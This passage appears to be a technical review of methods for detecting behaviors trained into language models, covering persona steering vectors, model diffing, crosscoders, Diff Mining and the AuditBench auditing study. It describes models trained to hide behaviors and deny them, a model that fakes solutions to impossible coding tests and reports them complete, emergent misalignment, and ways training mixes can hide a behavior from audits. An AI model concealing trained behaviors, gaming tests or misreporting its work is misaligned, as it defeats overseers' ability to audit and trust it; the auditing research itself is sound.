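This vector can be used to measure the trait, because activations further along it suggest more of the trait. It can also be used to steer the model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that steering could correct unwanted traits introduced by fine-tuning. Such a correction assumes that a trait from training lies along a direction found by prompting.

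Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested something close to this assumption in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They prompted GPT-4o to give wrong answers about a single subject, such as car maintenance, and then fine-tuned GPT-4o on those answers, so the bad advice began as a prompted behavior. The fine-tuned model gave malicious answers on other subjects too. When a user asked for ways to make money quickly, it suggested robbing a bank. Researchers call this spread emergent misalignment.

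The OpenAI group used a network that splits activations into 2.1 million directions, and looked for directions that had become more active after fine-tuning. They steered the model along the 1,000 most promising and found ten that strongly controlled the malice. Adding one of these, which they named the "toxic persona", made the original GPT-4o malicious, and subtracting it suppressed the malice of the fine-tuned models. They capped the steering strength so that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. That limits the damage to the model's writing, but it is a crude check on whether the model can still do difficult work.

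The direction already existed in GPT-4o before fine-tuning, and training made the model use it in ordinary conversations. A reasoning model trained only with a reward for bad advice, with no bad answers to imitate, also became malicious. In its written reasoning it sometimes took on the persona "DAN", which comes from a well-known prompt for getting around safety training. This suggests that prompts and training can bring out the same character.

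This evidence does not fully cover an owner who has only an old prompt, because the OpenAI group found their direction by comparing models before and after training. A direction taken from prompts may be somewhat different. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) examined a Qwen model that had become misaligned through training on risky financial advice. The internal direction that mattered most had a cosine similarity of 0.171 with a toxic persona vector (identical directions have a cosine of 1, unrelated ones about 0). That is well above chance, since two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions typically reach only about 0.02, but the persona vector still accounts for only about 3% of the direction's squared length. The similarity to a "refusal" persona was slightly higher, at 0.175, so an investigator could not have identified the new trait as malice from this comparison.

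*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) compared trained vectors with vectors extracted from the model's activations, on nine behaviors in 18 models. The trained vectors, one per layer, were learned from 400 instructions, and the extracted ones came from three standard methods. Trained vectors scored 0.68 on average and the best of the extracted ones 0.17. Since both methods add one fixed vector to a layer, the gap must come from which vectors they add. For writing in bullet points, the scores were almost equal (0.89 and 0.88). For answering in French, like a pirate or like a grumpy critic, the extracted vectors did no better than adding no vector, although the trained ones only reached 0.19 to 0.43. Evidently, a behavior can have a simple direction that the standard methods fail to find.

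A direction taken from one kind of task may also fail on another. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026), vectors from prompts about writing style lost much of their effect when the model summarized texts or wrote emails. Steering worked best for traits that shape a whole text and worst for styles that are unusual or appear only in places. A question at the end of an answer appears in only one place, so a vector for it may not work well.

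Another way to use the old prompt is to put it back and watch what the model does. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, had a model answer questions under a system prompt that described an evil, flattering or fact-inventing character. They then fine-tuned two other models on the answers. The characters carried over to subjects outside the training data, and the evil one barely changed the models' scores on a general knowledge test. Prompts that suited the trained character made these models much more likely to comply with harmful requests.

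In a second experiment, Su and colleagues trained a model on 500 in-character answers, each following a trigger phrase, and 500 normal answers to the same questions without the phrase. The model showed almost no sign of the character until the trigger appeared. They report that the trained character, the trigger and the matching prompts have overlapping internal representations. In such cases, a prompt close to the original could expose a behavior that ordinary questions miss, even if nobody has located that behavior in the activations.

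### Playing a character and changing what counts as true

The directions discussed so far are for a manner or character. A persona prompt can also make a model state falsehoods, and training might teach the model only to state them, or it might change what the model represents as true. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tried to separate these cases using ten historical figures and five typical characters from past eras. For example, a model playing Darwin may affirm that light travels through an invisible substance called the luminiferous aether.

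They trained a truth probe on 800 true and 800 false statements. The probe is a simple formula that estimates from a model's activations whether a statement is true. They scaled it so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1, then measured how far training moved the scores of false claims that each character would have accepted. They also presented such claims as the model's own statements and challenged them ("Are you sure? Many experts disagree."). Separately, they tested whether the model would reason from the claims.

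Persona fine-tuning used 300 answers per character, which another model had written in that role. Open Character Training started from a short written description of the character's voice and worldview. A teacher answered with this description in its input, and the student learned to prefer those answers to its own out-of-character ones, then trained further on self-descriptions. For comparison, Sturgeon and colleagues used models with emergent misalignment. These are the results for Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights:

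| Training | Shift towards "true" | Defended false claims | Reasoned from them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The persona-tuned model gave the right identity 98% of the time and got a rating of 87 out of 100 for staying in character, compared with 59 for the prompted model. But the probe's scores for its false claims hardly changed, and when challenged, the model often withdrew those claims while still speaking as the character.

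Sturgeon and colleagues stress the difference between role-play and emergent misalignment, but their results also show a similarity between prompting and persona fine-tuning. With both methods, the probe rated falsehoods the character would have accepted higher than comparable ones the character would have rejected. The size of this effect was 0.86 with a prompt and 0.93 after fine-tuning, on a different scale from the table's. Neither method made the model represent the character's errors as facts. For this kind of persona, the trained version looks fairly similar to the prompted one inside the model.

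Open Character Training is the closest of these methods to context distillation, and the resemblance is weaker there. The truth direction also rotated. A newly trained probe had an average cosine of 0.82 with the original probe after persona fine-tuning, but only 0.40 after Open Character Training. Some effects appeared with both probes, but only the new one showed that the model had become less inclined to represent modern discoveries as true. An investigator who relied on the original probe would have missed that change, even though the model also denied modern truths more often than before.

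Both persona methods kept the character's system prompt in place during testing, so their results measure what training added to the prompt, not what remained without it. The 0.28 comes mainly from denials of historical atrocities and praise for those responsible, whereas the persona results concern outdated science and similar errors. Emergent misalignment still produced a larger shift in a control with the same amount of training. The probe may also partly measure how plausible a statement sounds. It can only help with behaviors that involve claims about the world, so it would not detect a habit such as ending answers with a question.

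*Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning* (Milano and Marocco, 2026) claims a sharper contrast between prompts and training. The researchers gave two models 1,000 everyday scenarios, each with four numbered responses, and trained them to output only the number of a paranoid one. Afterwards, the Llama model gave threatening interpretations of ambiguous events an average probability of 89%, compared with 18% for a model trained on healthy choices. When asked whether people were trying to harm it, the fine-tuned model described a silent boss and friends who spread rumors. When they told an ordinary Qwen model to "act paranoid", it kept interrupting itself to explain that it was an AI and to recommend professional help.

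Milano and Marocco take this as a sign that fine-tuning changes the model's basic tendencies, while a prompt only produces a performance. But they described sample outputs and did not examine activations. The comparison is also uneven, because the fine-tuned model was trained to choose numbers and its training answers contained no disclaimers. If they had instead trained a student on the prompted model's answers, it would probably have copied the disclaimers along with the paranoia. The result shows that training can produce paranoid answers without the safety warnings, but not that training works through a different mechanism than prompting.

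### New mechanisms or new timing

Training might also change when a model uses a mechanism without changing the mechanism itself. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) investigated this for mathematical reasoning by comparing base models, which had not yet learned to reason at length, with "thinking" models trained from them. They sorted the sentences in each thinking model's reasoning into 5 to 15 categories of steps, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. Then they searched each base model for steering vectors that would make it take these steps.

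In a hybrid of the two models, the base model wrote the solution. Wherever the thinking model would have chosen a different next token, a program used the thinking model's activations to identify which kind of step was due, then added the vector for that kind of step to the base model's activations. If the base model already had the necessary mechanisms, the hybrid should come close to the thinking model's accuracy.

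For thinking models trained by reinforcement learning, the hybrid closed about 76% of the gap on average. With the largest of these models, it raised accuracy on school math problems from the base model's 69.5% to 95.5%, compared with 97.2% for the thinking model. The program steered only 5% to 12% of the tokens. Random vectors of the same size made the base model worse, so the improvement depended on which vectors were added as well as when. For thinking models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, the hybrid closed only 11% of the gap.

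Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while imitation also installs new ones. They have better evidence for the claim about reinforcement learning. However, the hybrid still needs the thinking model running beside it to choose when to use the mechanisms, and on harder problems the two largest models closed only 49% to 60% of the gap. The claim about imitation rests on a failure to find suitable vectors in the base models, and they admit that a better method might still find them.

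This result may not apply to context distillation, even though that is also imitation. DeepSeek-R1 was a different and much stronger model than its students, but in context distillation the teacher and student often start as the same model. The student then already has all the mechanisms the teacher uses and may only have to learn to use them without the prompt. An old prompt is therefore more likely to lead to the right direction after this kind of training than after training on conversations written by a larger model, as with the customer service agents that learned from Claude. This is a guess, because Venhoff and colleagues did not include a model distilled from its own prompted copy.

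## Can comparing the model before and after training reveal what was put in?

Suppose the old prompt is lost, or the developer won't hand it over. An auditor has only two copies of the model, one from before the training and one from after. She can't extract a persona vector, because she doesn't know which trait to ask for. But she can compare the two copies and look for what the training changed. Researchers call this model diffing.

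The methods in this section run the model from before training and the model from after it on the same text, then compare their activations, logits or finished answers. An auditor could also subtract one set of weights from the other, but that would leave her with billions of small, unlabeled numbers. Researchers test these methods on models that someone has deliberately given a hidden peculiarity, so that they can check the auditor's answer.

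### Averaging the differences

The simplest method uses text that has nothing to do with the training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both copies on 10,000 samples of ordinary text. They recorded the middle layer's activations h at each of the first five tokens, and for each position j they averaged the difference over the n samples:

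δ̄ⱼ = (1/n) Σᵢ ( h_trained(i, j) − h_original(i, j) )

When the differences are averaged over thousands of texts, those that depend on a text's topic should mostly cancel out, while a change that training produced on every text remains. Mazzawi and colleagues computed the same kind of average to turn a prompt into a steering vector, but they compared a model with and without its prompt.

Minder and colleagues translated these vectors into tokens in two ways. With the logit lens, they applied the model's last step to a vector to get a score for every token. With Patchscope, they gave the model a short pattern of words repeated after an arrow ("blue → blue"), replaced the last token's activation with a scaled copy of the vector, and recorded what the model predicted next. Because the pattern leads the model to repeat words, the prediction tends to be a token for whatever the vector represents.

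They also used the vectors to steer the trained model. While it answered 20 everyday requests, they added a multiple of one vector to every token's activation, choosing the largest multiple that left the answers coherent. They call the whole procedure the Activation Difference Lens.

One test model had acquired a preference for cats through training only on sequences of numbers, an effect known as subliminal learning. Its vector translated into tokens such as "cat", "kitty" and "tiger". When steered, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist by mentioning "cozy cat coffee".

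The 33 test models were built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, for example that cakes should bake at 450 degrees Fahrenheit. Six had become broadly misaligned through training on bad advice, six played a guessing game in which they kept a word secret, and one expressed a love of cats.

An AI agent (GPT-5) received the tokens and the steered answers, could send a few prompts to both copies, and then described what the training had been about. Another model graded the description from 1 to 5. For the false facts, a grade of 2 meant that the agent had identified the topic, and higher grades required particular facts. For comparison, some agents got ordinary answers to the same 20 requests in place of the lens results. The percentages are shares of the test models:

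| Agent | Further prompts allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With the lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Without the lens | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The lens clearly helps, but mostly in identifying the broad topic. Even with the lens, the agent got the details right for fewer than a third of the models, and an auditor looking for a particular instruction needs those details.

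But she may not need the copy from immediately before the training. Minder and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten of the false-fact models, comparing each to an earlier version from before chat training. The difference then also included everything chat training had changed, but the agent still did about as well.

### Why narrow training is so easy to detect

Minder and colleagues treat that last result as a warning, although it looks like good news. Chat training covers a wide range of subjects and skills, yet later training on a single subject, such as cake, obscured its effects. They suspect a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cake, the model can reduce its loss by becoming slightly more likely to talk about cake whatever the input.

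They tested this by undoing the change along δ̄ and nothing else. While the trained model ran, they replaced its activations with

h_trained − P( h_trained − h_original )

where P keeps only the part of a vector that lies along δ̄. In all three models they tried, this made the trained model worse at predicting its training documents. In two of them it also made the model better at predicting ordinary text, as one would expect if the constant readiness for cake was a mistake. The third, a Gemma model, had changed so much in training that replacing its activations along almost any direction did some damage.

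If overfitting causes the traces, more varied training data should weaken them. Minder and colleagues tested this by mixing ordinary web text into a fixed set of 40,000 documents containing false facts. Adding one ordinary text for every ten of these documents weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts, no agent's average grade was above 2, and with twice as much ordinary text, steering barely made the model's answers resemble the training documents.

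Mixing in ordinary text also made the Llama model learn the false facts less well, so part of the trace may have disappeared because there was less to find. The other two models still learned the facts fairly well, so for them the ordinary text mainly hid the behavior from the lens and did little to prevent it. A developer could deliberately hide a behavior the same way with little effort.

The main objection to most published successes in model diffing is that the test models are too easy, because their creators trained them on one subject. When Minder and colleagues applied the lens to ordinary chat training, they found little or no trace. Training for a whole professional domain gave results between those for single-subject training and chat training.

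The lens could reveal some absorbed prompts and miss others. Dennis and colleagues trained their insurance agent only on insurance conversations, so the lens would probably show that the training was about insurance. Askell and colleagues distilled their prompt on web text and forum questions, which is more like the diluted mixtures. But they prompted for a polite manner, which probably affects most inputs in a similar way, and averaging preserves a uniform change. A rule that applies only when the user is upset would leave almost no trace in an average over unrelated text.

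### Looking for directions that only one model uses

An average also blends all of the changes into one vector per position. A crosscoder is meant to separate them. It is a small network that learns a dictionary of directions, usually many thousands, in which each direction has one version for the original model and one for the trained model. Given an activation a from the original and b from the trained model, it computes

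z = TopK( ½ (E₁a + E₂b) ),  â = D₁z,  b̂ = D₂z

The matrices E₁ and E₂ measure how strongly each direction is present. TopK sets all but the largest values to zero, so only a few directions represent each pair of activations. D₁ and D₂ contain the two versions of the dictionary. Training adjusts all four matrices until â and b̂ are close to a and b.

The auditor then compares the lengths of the two versions of each direction i:

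Rᵢ = ‖dᵢ, trained‖ / ( ‖dᵢ, original‖ + ‖dᵢ, trained‖ )

If a direction has the same length in both models, R is 0.5. If its length is 0.1 in the original and 0.9 in the trained model, R is 0.9, which makes the direction a candidate for something the training put in.

Early crosscoders produced many false candidates. Instead of TopK, they kept the number of active directions small with a penalty based on the sum of each active direction's two lengths. For a direction with lengths 1 and 0.1, the sum is 1.1, and dropping the shorter version reduces the penalty by 0.1. If the penalty used the joint length √(1² + 0.1²) ≈ 1.005, the reduction would be only 0.005. Penalizing the sum therefore pushes the crosscoder to assign directions to one model even when both models use them.

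*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes a follow-up experiment in which using the joint length in the penalty produced no one-model directions. The directions an auditor examines can therefore depend on a detail of the penalty. When one-model directions did appear, they were active about ten times as often as the shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated things. In a small dictionary, a shared direction reduces the error for both models, so a one-model direction has to be active more often to reduce the total error as much. Reserving some directions as shared and penalizing them less narrowed the difference.

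TopK avoids the penalty on lengths, but Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that false candidates may remain. Training can rotate a direction the model already had, as happened to the truth direction in Sturgeon and colleagues' experiments, and a crosscoder cannot distinguish a rotated direction from a new one. Barez and colleagues advise treating every direction that the crosscoder assigns to only one model as a hypothesis to test.

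In an alternative called stage-wise diffing, researchers first learn a dictionary for the original model alone. They then continue training the dictionary on the original model with the new training data, on the trained model with the old data, and finally on the trained model with the new data. Directions that appear only in the last stage probably come from the training itself, because the earlier stages cover the effects of new text alone and of a changed model alone. The method requires the new training data, and an auditor who had that data could start by reading it.

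With narrow training, crosscoders tend to have the opposite problem and miss the change. TopK leaves only a few places for each pair of activations, and a rare, small change contributes little to the total error, so shared directions take nearly all the places. *Delta-Crosscoder* reserves 80% of the dictionary for directions that the models don't share, and adds a second loss that covers only the difference between the models:

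L_Δ = ‖ (b − a) − (D₂ − D₁) z_Δ ‖²

Here z_Δ contains only the values for the reserved directions, so shared directions cannot help explain the difference. To make the difference larger, the researchers had each copy answer 100,000 everyday prompts, then ran both copies on all the answers.

They tried this on ten test models of the four kinds Minder and colleagues had used. For each model, they examined only the three directions most specific to the trained model, and counted a success if steering along one of them changed the behavior and the texts that activated it most strongly matched the training. The new method succeeded on all ten models, a crosscoder with designated shared directions on six, and plain TopK versions on no more than five. When the researchers compared two identical copies of a Llama model, every R for the reserved directions was between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method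 did not produce a false difference.

By default, they also trained their crosscoder on some of the model's training data, which an auditor usually wouldn't have. They report that leaving it out made no qualitative difference.

Subtracting a direction found this way can also weaken the behavior. Subtracting the main direction from the misaligned models made their answers less harmful, but adding it to the original model caused misalignment more reliably than subtracting it repaired the trained models. Subtracting the direction from the cat-loving model barely changed ordinary conversation, but when asked for its favorite animal, the model replied that it had none.

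The misaligned models also had a direction that controlled refusals. Subtracting it made them comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. An auditor who subtracted every direction that training had changed could therefore remove the model's safeguard against harmful requests.

Delta-Crosscoder identified the training topics about as well as the Activation Difference Lens, except for the cat-loving model, where it did worse. Unlike the lens, it gives the auditor separate directions to test and doesn't need an agent to question the model. But all ten test models had narrow training, so the objection that such training leaves unusually strong traces applies to these results too.

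### Counting the tokens that rise

Diff Mining works without activations and only needs the logits of both copies. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, three of whom had also worked on the Activation Difference Lens, run both copies on ordinary web text. For each token v that could come next after a context x, they compute how much training raised its logit:

Δᵛ(x) = ℓᵛ_trained(x) − ℓᵛ_original(x)

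At each position they pick out the K tokens with the largest rises. The score of a token is the number of positions at which it was picked:

s(v) = Σₙ Σₜ 1[ v is among the K largest rises at position t of text n ]

The auditor reads a list of the K highest-scoring tokens. By default, Kocher and colleagues use the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts and set K to 100.

Here is a small invented example for a model that has learned to end its answers with a question, with K = 2, four tokens and three positions. The numbers are the changes in logits:

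| Token | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Times picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "?" | +0.4 | +1.1 | +0.8 | 3 |
| "Would" | +0.9 | +0.6 | +0.1 | 2 |
| "blue" | 0.0 | +0.2 | +0.5 | 1 |
| "the" | +0.1 | +0.3 | −0.1 | 0 |

The auditor's list would be "?" and "Would". This works even if both tokens are unlikely. A rise of 1.1 roughly triples a token's odds, so if "?" had a 1 in 100,000 chance at the second position before, it now has about 3 in 100,000. The model would still almost never print a question mark there, so someone reading its output would not notice the change.

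Logit-difference amplification, which Aranguri and McGrath proposed in 2025, uses the same difference to generate text. A program adds a multiple of Δ to the trained model's logits before it picks each token, which amplifies the changes made by training. Suppose the odds of some unwanted opening word are 1 to 1,000 in the trained model and 1 to 1,000,000 in the original. Adding the difference once multiplies the odds by another 1,000, so the word appears about half the time. This helps an auditor see rare behaviors in full sentences. But as Kocher and colleagues point out, bringing out a very unlikely token may require a multiple so large that the text becomes incoherent first. Diff Mining avoids this problem because it only counts tokens and doesn't generate text.

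Counting may also be the better answer to the objection about narrow training. Kocher and colleagues tested this on small Qwen models trained on the false cake facts, mixed with anywhere from no ordinary text to twice as much ordinary text as cake documents. At every ratio, Diff Mining found a larger share of relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens, and an agent given its token list described the training better. Mixing in ordinary text seems to obscure the training much less in the logits than in the averaged activations.

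This reply covers one subject and one model with 1.7 billion weights. A mix of two parts ordinary text to one part text about cake is still very narrow compared with the training of a commercial model. In many cases, the ordinary text also pushed pornographic words up the list, which could mislead an auditor who didn't know about this effect.

A harder test used an auditing game created by Marks and colleagues. They had trained a model to believe that reward models (the models that score answers during training) have 52 biases, all invented. One was that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. They then trained the model to hide these beliefs. Kocher and colleagues ran Diff Mining once on a public copy of this experiment, built on a Llama model with 70 billion weights, and found tokens related to at least a third of the biases.

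The token "AI" was among the 100 tokens that rose most at about 60% of positions, "Kotlin" (a programming language) at 14.9% and "chocolate" at 12.5%. With random picks, an average token would appear at 0.1% of positions or less. But plain words such as "for" and "in" reached about 7%, so these three tokens stand out less than the random baseline suggests. The results also depended on the text used. Multilingual text brought up color words, which belong to a bias about answers in Spanish, and school math problems brought up "odds", from a bias about how to write probabilities.

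Finding a third of the biases in one pass is a good result for so little work, but Kocher and colleagues already knew the biases when they matched tokens to them. An auditor who didn't know the biases would see "chocolate", "aluminum" and "decimal". She would know what to ask the model about, but not that it adds chocolate to recipes or prefers numbers with a decimal place.

When a model has learned several things, a single list also mixes them together. Kocher and colleagues therefore tried non-negative matrix factorization, which groups tokens that tend to rise at the same positions. For a model trained on false facts about both cake and comments in Python code, one group contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained mostly programming terms. A third was almost entirely fragments in capital letters, an unintended effect of the headings in the invented training documents.

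### Reading only the answers

All of these methods require access that outside auditors often don't have. Companies that sell access to a model rarely share its activations, and many limit customers' access to its logits. Is it enough to compare the text that the two copies write?

In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) collected answers from pairs of models to 1,000 real user prompts. In their first method, a language model lists the differences between the two answers to each prompt, a program groups similar differences, and a language model sums up each group as a claim such as "model A uses more tables". Their second method uses a sparse autoencoder, which is like a crosscoder for a single model. A separate "reader" model processes all the answers, the autoencoder splits the reader's activations into directions, and the directions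 that are active more often for one model's answers become the claims.

A judge then checked each claim on 500 new prompts. Kempf and colleagues recorded how often the claimed behavior appeared (frequency) and, when it did, how often the claim was right about which model showed it (accuracy). The two methods did about equally well on both measures. The language model's claims were more abstract and usually easier to use. For example, the language model reported that a model gave harmful advice, while the autoencoder method reported more connecting words in sentences that encourage harmful actions.

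The first pair included a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice. The claim about harmful advice had 100% accuracy but a frequency of 3.4% (17 of the 500 prompts). Only the language model detected that training had shortened the average answer from 496 tokens to 68. On two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, both methods found changes that Google had not documented. For example, the newer version used tables in 13.9% of its answers, up from 0.7%.

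Both methods failed to reveal that a Gemma model had learned to assume its user was a woman, though they correctly showed that its answers had become shorter and sloppier. Kempf and colleagues reexamined the answers and found that the model had never stated its assumption in them.

Reading the answers, however carefully, cannot reveal a behavior that never appears in them. If an absorbed rule affects one prompt in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 prompts has about a 63% chance of including at least one affected prompt, and a single case would not form a group.

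This study leaves open whether looking inside a model helps, because the autoencoder was applied to the reader model and neither method examined the internals of the two models being compared. In Minder and colleagues' experiment, the agent found the topic for 39% of models without access to the internals and 91% with it. However, the agent without access had at most 70 answers from each copy of the model, while Kempf and colleagues used 1,000. An auditor can easily both compare answers and examine internals, though for a habit as common as ending answers with a question, comparing answers would be enough.

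### Topics are easier to find than procedures

Most of the test models learned a topic, a set of facts or a preference, which are the easiest things to recognize from a list of words. A scaffold mostly contributes rules for what to do in particular situations, such as reloading a saved workbook before declaring it finished. None of the experiments described here tested whether an auditor could recover a multi-step procedure that a model had learned from a scaffold.

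A few comparisons come fairly close to revealing what was put in. One set of models was trained to play a guessing game in which they had to give hints, never say the secret word and never confirm a correct guess. In one of these models, Delta-Crosscoder found a direction for caution and another for speaking in riddles. These reflect the style of the game but not its rules. Kocher and colleagues applied Diff Mining to a Llama model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's written solutions, and the top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe", "Perhaps" and "Okay". An auditor could guess from these tokens that the model had learned to think aloud and hesitate, but could not tell what it checks or in what order.

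Diff Mining was also applied to a model trained to love mathematics, based on a written description of its character. This training is closer to absorbing a prompt, and the method returned words for mathematics in many languages, the first of them at 84.6% of positions. But the model talks openly about its love of mathematics, so an auditor would have little need for the list.

Part of the difficulty comes from the methods. Diff Mining adds up counts over all positions, so the order of the tokens doesn't affect the sum. The Activation Difference Lens averages over texts in which the procedure probably never starts. For the insurance agent, both would probably return words like "claim" and "policy", and swapping two steps of the flowchart would not change those words. A crosscoder shows which inputs activate each direction, so it might reveal the condition that triggers a step if the auditor's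 text includes such cases.

The student model from *Harness-Zero* would make a good test. Ye, Lu and colleagues have the original model, the trained one, and detectors for 28 behaviors that the scaffold produced. An auditor could compare the two models without seeing the list of behaviors and try to write that list herself.

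## Can an auditor find the behavior without the earlier model or the prompt?

Most people who want to check a model have neither the prompt that was trained into it nor a copy from before that training. They can still question the model and have it continue unfinished texts. If they have the weights, they can also examine its activations.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave each of 56 models a hidden behavior and measured how well an AI agent could identify it. In half of the models, the behavior had started out as a prompt, so the experiment tests fairly directly whether an auditor can find an instruction that was trained into the weights.

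### Hidden behaviors that began as prompts

All 56 models are versions of Llama with 70 billion weights, trained to play an invented assistant called PRISM-4. Together they have 14 behaviors. Some, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others appear only in particular circumstances. One model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. When another is given an impossible programming problem, it writes code that just outputs what the tests expect and presents it as a complete solution.

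Sheshadri and colleagues used two methods to train each behavior into a model. In one, transcript distillation, they gave a version of Claude Sonnet a system prompt that described the behavior and told it never to reveal these instructions. Another Claude model played the user and steered the conversation toward situations where the behavior should appear. They fine-tuned Llama on 3,000 of these conversations, without the system prompt, and 3,000 ordinary ones. Dennis and colleagues made their customer service agents in much the same way.

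The other method used 40,000 invented documents about PRISM-4, such as accounts of evaluations in which it had shown the behavior. These documents describe the behavior, whereas the conversations only demonstrate it.

Many of the trained models confessed when asked about hidden behaviors, which would have made the test too easy. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore collected questions that drew confessions from a prompted Claude and had a model rewrite the answers so that they revealed nothing. In the weaker form of training against confession, they fine-tuned the models on the rewritten answers. The stronger form, KTO, also made the original confessions less likely. They produced 56 models by combining 14 behaviors, two ways of training them in and two ways of training against confession.

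The investigating agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model it was investigating and write system prompts for it. In 12 of the 13 configurations it also had an extra tool, and five of these tools used the investigated model's activations. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent had to name ten possible behaviors, and another model judged whether any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times for each model and configuration, or 11,648 times in all.

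### How often the agent succeeded

With chat alone, the agent found the behavior in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. With this tool, a helper model writes up to 100 varied openings at a time, the audited model continues each one as plain text outside the chat format, and the agent reads all the continuations.

The tool's average is high because of the models trained on documents, where it reached 86.6% after the weaker training against confession and 82.6% after the stronger. These models had learned to continue documents about PRISM-4, which is what the tool prompts them to do. Since the four groups of models are equal in size, the tool's average on the transcript-distilled models works out to only about 31%.

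Tools that inspect a model's internals also helped little on these models. After the weaker training against confession, the agent's average success rate was 34.4% with these tools and 33.5% with chat alone. On the document-trained models, the same tools raised the rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. After the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on both kinds of model. The agent did worst on models that combined transcript distillation with the stronger training. It averaged 22.2% across the configurations, and no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

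For the owner of a model with an absorbed prompt, these figures are more relevant than the 58.0%. They suggest that an agent like this one misses the instruction at least two times out of three, even with ten guesses. A more capable agent with a larger budget might do considerably better. But Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be unusually easy to audit, since each was narrowly trained on one explicit behavior.

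One tool, which makes the model write the user's message instead of the assistant's reply, did recover a conditional rule from a transcript-distilled model. With this tool, the model that favors Anthropic's researchers wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then tried messages from users at several AI companies, noticed the difference in treatment and identified the behavior in 14 of 16 runs. Surprisingly, the model had apparently learned which users the behavior was meant for, even though Sheshadri and colleagues had trained it only on the assistant's side of the conversations.

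### Having the evidence and not using it

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent. A judge that knew the hidden behavior decided whether each tool's output contained strong evidence of it. Some tools did well on this test but were little help to the agent, a difference the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

The agent often didn't use the tool enough. When it had to write the openings for text completion itself, it didn't use the tool at all in two thirds of runs. It succeeded in only about 15% of runs on the document-trained behaviors that the automated version reliably brought out.

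Other tools misled the auditor. A steering vector meant to make the models more honest often made them admit to faults they didn't have, and the auditor's success rate fell to 22.3%. Another tool supplied summaries of conversations in which a program called Petri had tested the model, mostly for sabotage. Agents that read these summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used their questions to follow up ideas from Petri's tests, such as self-preservation. They identified a model that defers to users more often (41 of 64 runs, up from 17), but identified one that withholds information to protect animals less often (37 of 64, down from 60).

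Evidence of a behavior is also much easier to recognize if you already know what the behavior is. For the model that cheats on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder picked out a direction for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. Anyone who knew about the cheating would see the connection, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed it. In another case, the summaries described a model growing steadily more enthusiastic over a conversation. This was its hidden behavior, but agents mistook it for flattery.

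Researchers usually know the right answer when they judge a new auditing tool, as Kocher and colleagues did when they matched tokens to the 52 invented biases. AuditBench suggests that such judgments can be far too optimistic.

### Asking the model

The simplest method is to ask the model what it has learned to do. Betley and colleagues (2025) reported that fine-tuned models can sometimes describe a tendency that no training example mentioned. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated three of that team's experiments in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*. They trained one model to prefer risky gambles, another to write insecure code, and others to steer a user into saying a secret word, then asked the models about these tendencies. The risk-taking model described itself correctly every time, the insecure coder 82% of the time, and the word-steering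 models 68% to 72% of the time.

These rates are high partly because the questions name the trait being tested. "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" is useful only to an auditor who already suspects something about risk. If training has made a model favor anything risky, it might also answer "risk" without representing any fact about itself. Adding one fixed steering vector to the original model reproduced nearly all of the effect, which gives this explanation some support. The vectors for risk and for insecure code were also unrelated, so the models probably hadn't acquired a general ability to report on themselves.

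When Sheshadri and colleagues released the AuditBench models, they reported results for a harder version of this question, with prompts that didn't name the behavior. Before any training against confession, the models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of the prompts, and those distilled from transcripts on about 9%. A model trained on descriptions of a behavior has already seen it put into words, while a model trained on examples of it has to come up with its own description, which is hard, as it is for skilled people describing what they do automatically.

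Self-report may be even less useful for tendencies that nobody trained in on purpose. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict how often they would do things like give in to pushback or misuse a tool, then measured their behavior. The correlation was only 0.04, rising to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test items. But the models' predictions of how "capable AI agents in general" would act on the same items matched their own behavior about as well (0.28). Their answers seem to reflect general knowledge about AI assistants, which wouldn't help an auditor find what is peculiar to one model.

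### Training a model to report its own training

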